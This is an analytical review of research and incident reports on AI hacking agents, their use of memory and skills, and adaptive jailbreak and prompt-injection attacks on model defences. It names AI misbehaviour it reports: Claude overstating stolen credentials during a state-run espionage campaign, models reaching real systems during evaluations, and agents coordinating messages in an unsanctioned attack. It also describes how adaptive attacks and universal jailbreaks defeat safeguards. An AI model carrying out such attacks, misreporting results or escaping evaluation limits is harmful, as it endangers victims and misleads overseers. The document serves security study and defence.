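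Making a program crash is much easier than taking control of it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym but only 25.95% on ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can use known flaws to run unauthorised code. A specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, scored 85.6% and 39.5%. The benchmarks contain different tasks, so the gap only roughly measures the extra difficulty. It is also narrowing. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber reached that score by November 2026.

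ExploitGym omits some of the difficulty of a real attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a harder test, ExploitBench, that leaves more of the target's protections on and gives the agent less information about the flaw. On a live system, an attacker may also have to identify the running software and avoid detection.

CyberGym's agents get a lot of help by comparison. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a description of the flaw alone raised the share of flaws GPT-4.1 reproduced from 3.5% to about 9%. SelfOp's test tasks all included descriptions, so its results are weak evidence on whether a learned skill would help an agent find new flaws. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a newer benchmark of 920 tasks, covers finding, reproducing and fixing flaws, and could be used to test whether skills help with the whole process.

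Defenders are also developing agents that learn from experience. *Learning from Repair Experience* (2026) describes EvoRepair, an agent that reviews its attempts to fix flaws and stores the lessons for later repairs. According to the paper, these lessons can carry over to other datasets, programming languages and models.

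## Experiments in which stored notes did not help

CyberEvolver solved targets that plain retrying could not, and SelfOp's skills helped agents with tasks they had never seen. But other researchers gave hacking agents notes or written advice and found little or no benefit. Some of these agents didn't need notes, and others already solved most of the tasks without them. The results are therefore weaker evidence against memory than they first appear, but they help show when notes are likely to be useful.

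### Notes for an agent that had forgotten nothing

PentestGPT is an open-source system that uses language models for penetration testing, which is red teaming of computer systems and networks. Its original version often failed because it lost track of what it had already found. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, University of Virginia, September 2026) tested whether a record of earlier findings would help.

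A record of what the agent had already examined on the current target was added to two versions of PentestGPT. In the older version, running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, the model proposes each command and a person types it in and returns the output. The newer version, running on Claude Opus 4.8, needs no human operator. A supervising model chooses each task and a second model carries it out. The record started empty in every episode, so it was not persistent memory. It could save the agent from repeating work, but it couldn't carry a lesson from one target to the next.

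The newer version took full control of all three practice machines in every run that counted, with or without the record. The table shows averages over three runs, except for Metasploitable 2 with the record, where the average is over two.

| Practice machine | Decisions without record | Decisions with record | Cost without record | Cost with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | $0.82 | $0.79 |
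| Bob | 9.3 | 9.0 | $5.99 | $5.98 |
| Tr0ll | 9.0 | 6.3 | $3.60 | $3.04 |

The agent did use the record; on Bob, the supervising model consulted it before 16 of its 27 decisions. Three runs are too few to tell whether the apparent improvement on Tr0ll is real, because the cost of attacking Bob without the record ranged from $1.84 to $10.28. The agent also never repeated a task on Tr0ll, with or without the record, so the record had no wasted work to prevent.

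The same was true of the other two machines. The supervising model normally sees only the latest part of the agent's history, including its last four completed tasks, so older findings can drop out of view. This didn't happen on targets that took fewer than ten decisions on average. Lovelace and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment therefore can't show whether a record would help an agent that does lose track of earlier findings.

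The older version ran with the record on only one target, Metasploitable 2, which it had already solved in all five runs without one. It still needed an average of 2.4 rounds of reasoning, but each round took 286.6 seconds instead of 99.3, or 2.9 times as long, because the model had to write an update to the record every time. The newer version avoided most of this extra time by having ordinary code copy the findings.

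In every comparison, the agent already succeeded every time, so the record could not have raised the success rate. The older version failed on Bob and Tr0ll, where the record might have helped, but the researchers switched to the newer version before testing that.

Reading notes can also use up turns that an agent needs for its task. In an early design, the model carrying out the tasks could consult the record, as the supervising model could. On one task with a tight turn limit, it spent so many turns on lookups that it stopped one step short of full control of the machine. The researchers then let only the supervising model use the record.

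### Failures of planning

Lovelace and colleagues suggest that poor planning limits these agents more than poor memory. They reviewed three failed runs of the older version, one on Bob and two on Tr0ll. In all three, the agent kept trying small variations of a failing approach, although its transcript already contained information that pointed to a way forward. In one run, it had seen the password it needed but didn't recognise it.

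Forgetting did play a part in one of the three runs. For roughly the first two thirds of that run, the agent repeated analysis it had already done. A record of that analysis might have prevented the repetition, but the run failed because the agent misread a new clue.

The researchers also ran the newer version three times on Enigma, a longer challenge from the training platform Hack The Box, using Claude Opus 5 and no record. The agent used all 60 decisions in each run without breaking in. It spent nearly all its effort mapping and testing the target. In the final records of two runs, it never tried to exploit anything it had found, and in the third it tried four times.

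No task in these runs had exactly the same objective as an earlier one, which Lovelace and colleagues take as evidence that the agent was dividing the problem into ever smaller parts, not forgetting its findings. But exact matching could miss repeated tasks, because an agent that had forgotten a task might well word it differently the second time. By a looser count, the agent returned to the same two parts of the target 20 to 25 times per run. The researchers found that it had recorded new evidence before each return, which supports their interpretation. Running Enigma again with the record switched on would test that interpretation directly.

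### 180 runs with different amounts of advice

*STRIATUM-CTF* (Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues, 2026), a study at Florida State University, tested advice from earlier work. It ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 15 capture-the-flag challenges. The agent attempted each challenge three times with each of four sets of documents, for 180 runs of up to an hour. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same runs as a test of skills.

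The smallest set only described the agent's tools. The others added instructions for finding things in the documents, plus lessons from past debugging sessions, structured guides to different kinds of attack, or both. The agent received the whole set at the start of each run, whereas an agent normally loads a skill only when a task calls for it.

| Documents | Length (tokens) | Successful runs (of 45) | Success (%) |
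|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions only | 591 | 35 | 77.8 |
| With lessons from past sessions | 12,865 | 37 | 82.2 |
| With attack guides | 17,253 | 38 | 84.4 |
| With everything | 36,001 | 39 | 86.7 |

The lessons added 4.4 percentage points, or two more successes in 45 runs, and the full set added 8.9. If the documents made no difference, chance would still produce gaps at least this large about 71% of the time (p = 0.71). Successful runs weren't faster either, averaging 8.7 minutes with tool descriptions only and 10.5 with the full set.

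The experiment was too small to detect a moderate benefit, so these results don't show that the advice was useless. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the full set runs from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6, which includes the gains SelfOp achieved. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 290 runs with each set of documents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.9 points.

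The totals also depend on very few challenges. The agent solved one challenge in all three runs with the full set and never with any other set, which accounts for three of the extra successes. It solved another in all three runs with only tool descriptions, but only once with the full set.

### A lesson that may have been false

In one challenge, the agent had to work out a secret code from tiny differences in how long a program took to respond. It failed every time with only tool descriptions, and also when the lessons were added. It succeeded in two of three runs with the attack guides, but in only one of three when given everything.

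Chacko and colleagues attribute that last drop to an overly broad conclusion in the notes, drawn from a few past sessions, that steered the agent towards a technique that works on many challenges but not on this kind.

The evidence that it happened here is weak. The difference between two successes and one is a single run, and Hugglestone and colleagues report that the agent also fell back on the unsuitable technique when it had no guidance about timing. The lessons may simply have failed to correct a habit the model already had. The amount of text may also have mattered, since the testers noted that, with the full set, the agent sometimes "forgets things and ignores instructions".

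### Good feedback or easy tasks

Chacko and colleagues propose that written advice adds little when an agent's tools already give it fast, consistent and clearly structured feedback. If a tool immediately reports what went wrong, the agent can correct itself without having read a warning. Lessons from past runs would then only partly summarize feedback the agent is about to receive anyway.

The hypothesis implies that the same advice would help more if the tools returned raw, unstructured output. The 180 runs can't test this because the agent had the same tools in all of them. SelfOp's agents still gained from written skills even though they could test their attempts on a working copy of the program, which counts against a strong version of the hypothesis.

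A simpler explanation is that the tasks were too easy. The agent solved nine of the 15 challenges in every run, whichever documents it had, so advice could affect the results only on the other six. On those six, success rose from 44.4% with only tool descriptions to 66.7% with all the documents. That is a substantial increase, but with 18 runs per set of documents it could be chance (p = 0.58 across all four sets). Both explanations may be partly right. To separate them, researchers would need harder challenges and two versions of the tools, one with structured feedback and one without. Both papers propose experiments along these lines.

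### Skills written by people and by models

Chacko and colleagues contrast their result with SkillsBench, a benchmark that measures how much skills help agents with work in fields from finance to cybersecurity. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that in the benchmark's original results, skills written by people raised success by an average of 16.2 points, while skills the models wrote for themselves lowered it by an average of 1.3.

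The current version of *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 87 tasks and newer models, and it reports a sharper contrast between human-written and model-written skills. Human-written skills produced an average gain of 16.6 points across 18 combinations of model and scaffold. In the three combinations where model-written skills were also tested, they reduced success by 8.1 to 11.5 points.

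In the current version, the model writes its skills before it solves the task, so it has no record of successes and failures to learn from. The result therefore doesn't show that models can't learn from experience. Li and colleagues found that some of the skills were wrong but written with confidence. In other cases the agent never found the skill it had written, or writing it took effort away from the task. SelfOp's models learned from scored attempts, so the two results don't really conflict.

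The gain from human-written skills probably overstates how much skills help in general, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Even among the 87 tasks they kept, skills lowered success on 13. Some of these skills prescribed a needlessly complicated procedure or replaced a better approach the agent would have used by default.

On the benchmark's seven cybersecurity tasks, human-written skills raised success from 29.5% to 48.4%, a larger gain than the overall average. This is some evidence against the idea that security work benefits little from written advice, but seven tasks is a small sample. On one intrusion-detection task, success rose from zero to 81.5%. If that task is among the seven, it accounts for about 12 of the 19 points gained.

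Length seems to matter too. Scores rose by 19.0 points on tasks with short skills and 21.5 on tasks with standard-length ones, but by only 0.7 on tasks with the most exhaustive ones. These are different tasks, so length may not fully explain the difference, but Florida State's 36,000 tokens of documents might have worked better in a shorter form.

### What agents lose during a long attack

A recent review seems to contradict the Virginia study. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes the review, in which five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, examined 111 studies. They found that agents can often handle the separate stages of an attack but lose track of passwords, connections and routes through the network when they move from one stage to the next. In one benchmark they cite, agents completed the full sequence only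 31% of the time.

Many of these failures involve wrong rather than missing information. According to Markovic, agents act on outdated facts or attach facts to the wrong machine or account. The reviewers attribute most failed attempts to move between machines to an outdated picture of the network. An agent that had stored every finding could still fail in this way, so storing more would not necessarily help.

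*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 200 failed runs from five systems by cause to measure how common forgetting is.

| Cause of failure | Share of failed runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Missing tools or knowledge, or errors in using them | 42 |
| Forgetting earlier findings | 18 |
| Committing too early to one approach | 16 |
| Exploring too much or too little before acting | 12 |
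| Failing to link the steps of an attack | 12 |

Forgetting caused more failures than either of the two planning problems in the middle of the table, but those two together account for 28%. The categories also overlap, since agents that failed to link their steps had often lost information between stages. The results are therefore consistent with both the reviewers' emphasis on lost information and the Virginia researchers' emphasis on planning. The mix of causes also depends on the length of the attack. On web tasks of one to three steps, better tools resolved 68% of failures. On a network where attacks took five to ten steps, 79% of failures persisted whatever tools the agent had.

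Deng and colleagues then built their own successor to PentestGPT and added its components one at a time.

| Version | Web tasks solved (%) | Machines taken over (of 13) | Network computers taken over (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54 | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68 | 9 | 2 |
| With better planning as well | 77 | 11 | 3 |
| With memory as well | 85 | 12 | 4 |

Memory added eight points on the web tasks, nearly as much as planning did. Its gain of one machine out of 13 is less certain, because results varied by about one machine between trials. The researchers also added memory last and never tested it without the new planner, so its benefit might depend on a planner that can use it.

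Surprisingly, memory helped on the web tasks, even though most of them are short. One possible reason is that this component, besides storing findings, selects the facts that bear on the current step and condenses older text, so the model has less irrelevant material to read. Like the Virginia record, it works within a single session, and Deng and colleagues say it doesn't solve the problem of continuing an attack across several sessions.

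In their comparison of hacking systems, Peng and colleagues describe one agent that wrote notes frequently but read them only twice in all the logs. It first read them while summing up at the end of a task. The second time, a note misled it into repeating a fruitless approach. In another system, the code included a function for saving discoveries, but the developers had not connected it to any agent.

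A third system automatically added its important findings to every prompt, and the agent used them to complete a challenge that required combining several flaws. These systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of memory, but it suggests that saving a finding is of little use unless the agent sees it again when it needs it.

Outside advice can also be poorly suited to the target. When Peng and colleagues removed the reference libraries from six systems, three improved, one from a score of 42 to 57. The libraries had often returned material that didn't match the target and misled the agent.

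### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict may come from the length of the tasks, because a record of findings can't help until an agent starts to lose them. The Virginia agent needed about nine decisions for each of its two longer targets and lost nothing along the way, whereas the reviewers were looking at attacks with many stages, often across several machines.

The experiments also left different amounts of room for improvement. Success without notes was 100% in the Virginia comparisons and 78% at Florida State, but only 38% for SelfOp's smaller model. A high starting rate makes a benefit harder to detect but doesn't rule one out, since MemoAttack gained 21 points from memory despite starting at 72%.

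The notes also differed in quality. SelfOp kept only lessons that recurred across several practice tasks, whereas the Florida State lessons may have included conclusions supported by only a few past sessions. SkillsBench's models had no earlier attempts to learn from.

The most important difference may be what the notes recorded. The Virginia record contained facts about one target, such as which parts the agent had already examined. A better list of facts won't help an agent that already has the facts it needs but chooses badly among them. SelfOp's skills were mostly procedures, and CyberEvolver could change an agent's whole approach after a failure, so both could improve the agent's planning. Stored experience could therefore help even if Lovelace and colleagues are right that planning is the main limit. Neither their experiment nor the Florida State one compared records of facts with records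 of procedure on attacks long enough for an agent to need both.

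## What is known about AI attack tools in real intrusions

The experiments described so far used benchmarks and practice machines, where researchers could read everything an agent did and stored. In 2025 and 2026, companies and government agencies also reported real attacks in which AI agents did much of the work. The public accounts do not document any tool that did better against one victim because of what it had stored while attacking another, though investigators would struggle to tell if one had.

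### How automation can look like learning

An automated attack tool carries out its steps without a person directing each one. It can be very capable without learning across victims, which would require it to keep something from one attack, use it in an attack on someone else and do better as a result.

Automation can sharply increase the number of breaches even if the attack tool never improves. If a tool breaks into 2% of the organisations it tries, and its operator goes from trying 100 a week to 1,000, the number of victims rises from two a week to 20. An investigator would need the tool's success rate to detect learning, but that requires counting failed attacks, which many organisations never notice or report. Even a rising success rate could come from a newer model, an update by the tool's developers or a switch to easier targets.

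Repeating a successful attack can also be mistaken for learning. In August 2026, attackers compromised customers' installations of PaperCut, a print management product. According to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), they used language models to test known flaws and compile lists of targets in a campaign against hundreds of organisations. The organisations all used PaperCut, so an attack that worked on one was likely to work on others. Saved attack code is a kind of stored experience, like the programs in Voyager's library, but reusing it doesn't make a tool better at attacking a target with a different weakness.

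### Notes on each target in the 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about an operation it had detected two months earlier. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

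In this system, Claude wrote files listing what it had found and done, which let the operators resume an interrupted attack or hand it to another team. These notes outlasted a single session, so they were a form of persistent memory. But Claude worked on each target separately, and the notes were mostly facts about that target. They resembled the record of findings in the University of Virginia experiment more than SelfOp's general skills. Anthropic did not report that later attacks went better because of earlier ones.

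Claude also overstated its results, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. Like the false flags that Peng and colleagues found, such claims could enter a tool's memory as successes.

### Google's findings on autonomous frameworks

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published by the company's threat intelligence group on 16 November, describes attackers moving from simple prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks. Information Age reports that in one case, attackers used agents to identify flaws from newly published security fixes, then to write and launch attacks without human intervention. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, said it was the first time Google had identified an attacker automating the whole sequence to gain unauthorised access.

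Google found a copy of a framework called exploit_agent on a server. The framework could analyse popular web applications and attack without asking a person for approval, and its files contained comments in Russian. Data on the server suggested that the operator was targeting French media, entertainment and education websites.

This is strong evidence of autonomy, but none of the behaviour that Information Age describes requires the tool to remember earlier victims. The information about each flaw came from the software maker's fix, so the tool could have used it just as well on its first day. Vanderlee also said that agents now try several routes and troubleshoot errors by themselves, which an agent can do within a single episode without keeping anything afterwards.

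According to CyberInsider, an earlier edition of Google's report drew on breach investigations, the company's tracking of known attackers, and activity its defences had detected. The report described a large password-stealing operation that one attacker built and launched with a multi-agent framework in under six hours. It also described an intrusion in which the attacker gave an AI coding chatbot prewritten instructions. Those instructions resemble a skill, but they would be evidence of learning only if a person or model had drawn them from earlier attacks.

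### CyberStrikeAI's reports on 19 organisations

*ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026), a report from TrendAI, the business security arm of the Japanese company Trend Micro, examines three server environments that attackers had used against Japanese organisations. These held tools, target lists, results and command histories, which gave TrendAI an unusually good view of what attackers kept. ARTEX is an autonomous security-testing framework that other companies had already linked to attacks in Japan and South Korea.

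The three cases differed greatly in how much the AI did (The Hacker News, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, 2026).

| Case | AI's role | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberStrikeAI | Ran the whole process, from looking for weaknesses to writing reports | A short period in October |
| Human-led attack | Helped a person plan and build tools | 24 days in August and September |
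| Experienced operator | Helped to write tools and scripts | At least six campaigns, January to October |

CyberStrikeAI is an open-source tool for penetration testing. It divided the work among 44 agents, but this does not show whether any agent remembered earlier tasks. TrendAI identified at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, that the tool had checked for exploitable weaknesses. For each organisation, the server held a report in the same format and an index of the evidence.

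These reports are the closest thing to stored experience in the 2026 findings. The agents would be learning if they read the reports before attacking another organisation and changed their approach as a result. TrendAI describes the reports as outputs of a structured process that the platform ran, which suggests they were meant for the operator rather than for the agents to learn from. Peng and colleagues found that even an agent that can read its notes may seldom do so.

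The experienced operator's case shows that an investigator who saw only the victims' logs could also mistake a person's learning for an improvement in the software. TrendAI's researchers noted that this operator had established habits for automating work and managing evidence. If the later campaigns went better than the earlier ones, the operator had most likely learned, since the AI only helped to build the tools.

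Trend Micro's *TrendAI Reports Nation State Activity in H1 2026 APT Activity Roundup* (2026), also published that summer, describes a more independent agent that explored a target's network and moved between its machines by itself. This again shows autonomy inside one network, but does not establish whether the agent carried over anything from a previous victim.

In all three Japanese cases, the attackers relied on familiar weaknesses such as outdated public systems and faulty settings. An attacker who can easily try thousands of organisations may have little need for a tool that learns, because after failing against one they can move on to the next. MemoAttack's memory helped most when the agent had few attempts. Learning would matter more to an attacker who wants to break into a specific, well-defended organisation.

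### What the British warning means by learning

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, issued a warning on 24 November 2026. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", its term for agent software built for red teaming that attackers now misuse. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents.

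The attacks varied in how autonomous they were. Some caused downtime, while others gave the attacker a foothold that either agents or people then used (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). The NCSC named ARTEX as the framework attracting the most attention. ARTEX was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. By the end of October, it had become common enough for Google to publish advice on recovering from such attacks (*ARTEX and Friends*, 2026).

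Only one phrase in this coverage sounds like a claim about learning. In Martin's summary of the warning, the frameworks are compared with human attackers and described as working faster, searching exhaustively, costing little to run and "instantly learning from their failures". "Instantly" suggests adjustment during an attack, as when an agent reads an error message and tries something else. The description would fit such an agent equally well whether it kept its lessons or started on the next victim with an empty memory.

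Other parts of the warning suggest automation rather than learning. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that a typical attacker could already get everything the agents' tools offered. It also said the frameworks are noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. A tool that had learned which approaches usually work might need fewer tries and so make less noise. The noise is only weak evidence against learning, because a tool could improve and still search exhaustively.

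The timing also has a simpler explanation than learning: many more people may have started using the same tools, which would multiply attacks even if no tool improved. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attacks had not yet risen in line with the record number of security fixes. By late November, the NCSC described a marked rise. It attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to ready-made frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

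### Why the attacker's memory is so hard to see

After a break-in, investigators mostly work with what remains on the victim's systems, such as login records, altered files and network traffic. From these they can work out what an attacker did and how quickly, but rarely why the agent chose one approach over another, because its instructions and notes are on another machine. An agent using a strategy library could leave almost the same traces as one following a fixed script.

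When an attacker uses an AI company's service, the company can examine the conversations, as Anthropic did in 2025. It can't do this when the attacker runs an open model on a private machine. The framework that Google found could use either local models or outside providers. If more attackers switch to local models, AI companies will be able to document fewer campaigns in as much detail as Anthropic did.

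Agents that escape a developer's own tests leave much fuller records. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had shared messages during an unsanctioned attack in July. These messages were a form of shared rather than individual memory. Investigators of a criminal attack could rarely recover such messages.

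Attackers sometimes leave their servers exposed, and investigators are finding many of these servers. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that investigators have found about 1,000 suspected servers since October, of which JPCERT/CC, Japan's centre for coordinating responses to computer attacks, was tracking 600 to 700. Most of them hosted AI tools such as ARTEX, which attackers used to look for weaknesses and steal configuration files.

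These servers could provide better evidence about learning than victims' logs, but finding a memory on one would not prove that the agent had learned, because it might never have used that memory. Public accounts tend to focus on speed and autonomy, so they might not mention a tool's memory even if investigators saw it.

Timestamps could show that a tool wrote a note after attacking one organisation and read it before attacking another. To find out whether the note helped, researchers could run the recovered tool on an isolated practice network with and without its stored notes, using the same model and number of attempts each time. They would need to repeat the test on several unfamiliar targets, because notes that helped only with the same product and flaw would show little more than the reuse of a working attack.

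## Attack success against a defence that does not change

All the laboratory agents described so far learned against targets that did not change. The table lists eight cases. Success rates are given for an agent with and without its stored material, except for AutoDAN-Turbo, which its developers compared only with rival methods.

| Case | What it stored | Length of learning | Fixed besides the target | Success without → with (%) | Extra attempts controlled for? |
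|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Named strategies | 50 warm-up requests, then five passes through 400 | Attacking model | 33.1 (best rival) → 57.7 | Partly |
| ASTRA | Lessons from successes and failures | One pass through 400 requests | Attacking model | 48.5 → 71.9 | Yes |
| MemoAttack | Strategies with their track records | 100 start-up requests, then 150 test requests | Attacking model | 72.0 → 93.3 | Yes, apart from start-up |
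| Revised prompts | Advice on one task | Up to 10 attempts per task | Model and control code | 80.6 → 81.4 | Yes |
| CyberEvolver | A revised scaffold for one target | Up to 16 attempts per target | Model | 29.5 → 43.0 | Yes |
| SelfOp, smaller model | One general skill | 128 practice tasks | Model and control code | 38 → 55 | Yes, one attempt per test task |
| Florida State documents | Past lessons and attack guides | None during the test | Model and tools | 77.8 → 86.7 | Yes |
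| PentestGPT record | Findings about one target | One episode | Model and scaffold | 100 → 100 | Yes |

ASTRA, MemoAttack, CyberEvolver and SelfOp show gains too large to come from retrying alone. The differences for revised prompts and the Florida State documents could easily be due to chance.

### Why the gains don't share a scale

The ranking of these gains depends on how they are measured. ASTRA's memory added the most percentage points, at 23.4, but MemoAttack's memory removed the largest share of failures, at 76%, compared with 45% for ASTRA, 27% for SelfOp and 19% for CyberEvolver.

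What counts as an attempt also varies widely between studies. In MemoAttack it is one new version of a message, while in the tests by Ullah and colleagues it can be 30 minutes of work by an agent. Success is measured differently too, by a judge model in MemoAttack and by whether the agent crashes a program in SelfOp. The benefit of memory also depends on how many attempts are allowed. MemoAttack's memory added 69 points within 20 attempts but only 21 within 80.

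The same method can score very differently across studies. AutoDAN-Turbo averaged a 57.7% success rate in its developers' tests. When Zhang and colleagues ran it against three newer models with about half as many attempts allowed, it succeeded on 75.3% to 81.3% of requests. The requests and the judge also differed, so the higher scores don't show that newer models are easier to jailbreak.

The choice of test requests alone can greatly change the measured success rate. Zhang and colleagues drew three sets of 50 requests from the same shuffled list. Against Kimi K2.5, TAP's success rate averaged 54.7%, with a standard deviation of 23 points across the three sets. Testing on only one set could have made TAP look much stronger or weaker than it was. MemoAttack's results varied by only about three points.

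### What a fixed set of attacks misses

Developers often test a defence on a stored collection of attacks that worked on earlier models. Suppose a filter blocks 99 of 100 known approaches, and the remaining one works on every request. A test that uses all 100 equally often gives an attack success rate of 1%. An attacker who notices which approach works and keeps using it will succeed every time from then on.

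The problem is worse if the developers built the defence using similar examples, because the defence may have learned to recognise those examples without becoming much harder to attack in other ways. In most uses of machine learning, doing well on familiar cases is valuable because most future cases will resemble them, but attackers have a strong incentive to look for unfamiliar ones.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how misleading such results can be. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each of 12 recent defences. Some of these defences protect against jailbreaks, and others against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email. The developers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

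| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | 3 | Over 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters that screen for attacks | 4 | Over 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Hidden checks that the attacker shouldn't know about | 2 | Over 80% for one, 95% for the other |

Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones on the same benchmark. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate was 2% with fixed attacks and 96% with adaptive ones. Against two of the defences that add wording to the prompt, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with fixed attacks to over 95% with adaptive ones.

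Lenient grading is unlikely to explain these results, because the researchers checked the attacks by hand. But they were testing whether each defence could fail, not how much effort an attacker would need to defeat it, so they assumed the attacker had a lot of computing power. They considered a defence insecure if an attacker could defeat it with a day of computing on a cluster of chips. They also gave the attacking program each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not be able to see. Their results are therefore better evidence of what a determined attacker can eventually achieve than of what a typical attacker will achieve.

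Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. The adaptive attack beat a hidden check called MELON 76% of the time with no knowledge of how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected group of cases, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because a case counted as a success if any one of them solved it. As with pass@k, many tries can produce a high score even when each try has a modest chance of success.

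The study adapted attacks to one defence at a time and did not test whether an attacker could use records from one defence to defeat the next one faster. It shows that a low attack success rate with fixed attacks is poor evidence of security, but it does not show how much persistent memory would help an attacker.

Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because these stop some unsophisticated attacks. They also cite earlier research on image classifiers, in which training produced meaningful resistance only when the attacks kept adapting as the model learned.

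### A benchmark whose attacks respond to failure

*MobileJailBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of adaptation into the test. The benchmark has 520 tasks for AI agents that operate a simulated phone with 28 apps. An automated checker compares the phone's state before and after each task, so the main success rate doesn't depend on a judge model.

The program first runs each harmful task as written. If the attack fails, it checks whether the agent refused or couldn't complete the task, then revises the attack. In later rounds, it keeps a revision only if the attack gets further than before. The harmful outcome and the test for success stay the same, so the program can't raise its score by switching to an easier goal.

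Across ten models, adaptation raised the average success rate from 69.6% to 85.9%. The first figure allows two tries at each task, but the adaptive attacks had more, so part of the 16-point gain may come from retrying. *MobileJailBench* also reports a 100% success rate against Qwen3.5-122B, but the ten-model comparison gives 98.6% for that model, or 138 of 140 tasks. The Qwen agent had carried out 89.3% of the tasks before the attacks adapted, which left little room for improvement.

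The gain ranged from 3.6 points for Kimi K3 to 32.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro had refused only 5.7% of the harmful tasks at first, and it completed just 49% of harmless ones, so its low initial attack success rate was probably due more to difficulty using a phone than to good safeguards. A fixed test can also overstate a defence's strength when failures caused by an agent's incompetence are counted as resistance.

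The agents also refused fewer tasks when the wording of the request made the harm less obvious, 6.6% on average compared with 26.8% for openly harmful requests. But the attack success rate was slightly lower for these tasks, at 56.4% compared with 59.8%, because the agents often tried them and failed to finish. More capable agents might finish many of them, even if their safeguards were no weaker.

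Models are hard to compare over time if the test keeps changing, so Wang and colleagues fix the tasks within each release and add new ones only to the next. They used weaknesses they had found to write 50 new tasks. Nine models other than Qwen3.5-122B carried out between 36% and 82% of these tasks on the first run, so the weaknesses were not specific to one model.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

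If determined attackers get past nearly every defence in the end, the success rate no longer separates strong defences from weak ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, instead compares how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests to the same system. AISI found one for every system it tested. This took 10 minutes of expert work for one leading system and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. Both attacks sought help with biological misuse and worked about equally well.

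This is good evidence that safeguards can increase the effort an attack requires, although it comes from one attack on each of two systems. Part of the difference arose because the expert could use a publicly known weakness against the first system but had to develop a new attack for the second. Someone who kept a record of the new attack could presumably have repeated it in far less than seven hours, as long as the safeguards stayed the same.

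AISI attributes the improvement to better safety training, live monitoring, and developers' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. Some of the protection therefore came from changing the defence as people discovered new attacks.

The improvement was also uneven. Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. According to Davies, some companies' latest models took around 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others took around five hours. More capable models were not reliably safer. In AISI's data, scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack.

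In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the hacking safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The six hours are close to the seven in the earlier biological test, but the two tests covered different kinds of misuse, so comparing them doesn't show whether safeguards had stopped improving.

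Measuring expert time also leaves out much of the work done by computers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers sending thousands of automated prompts to a system that had refused their request, until it complied. If agents take over more of the expert's work, attacks could require fewer human hours even if the safeguards stay the same.

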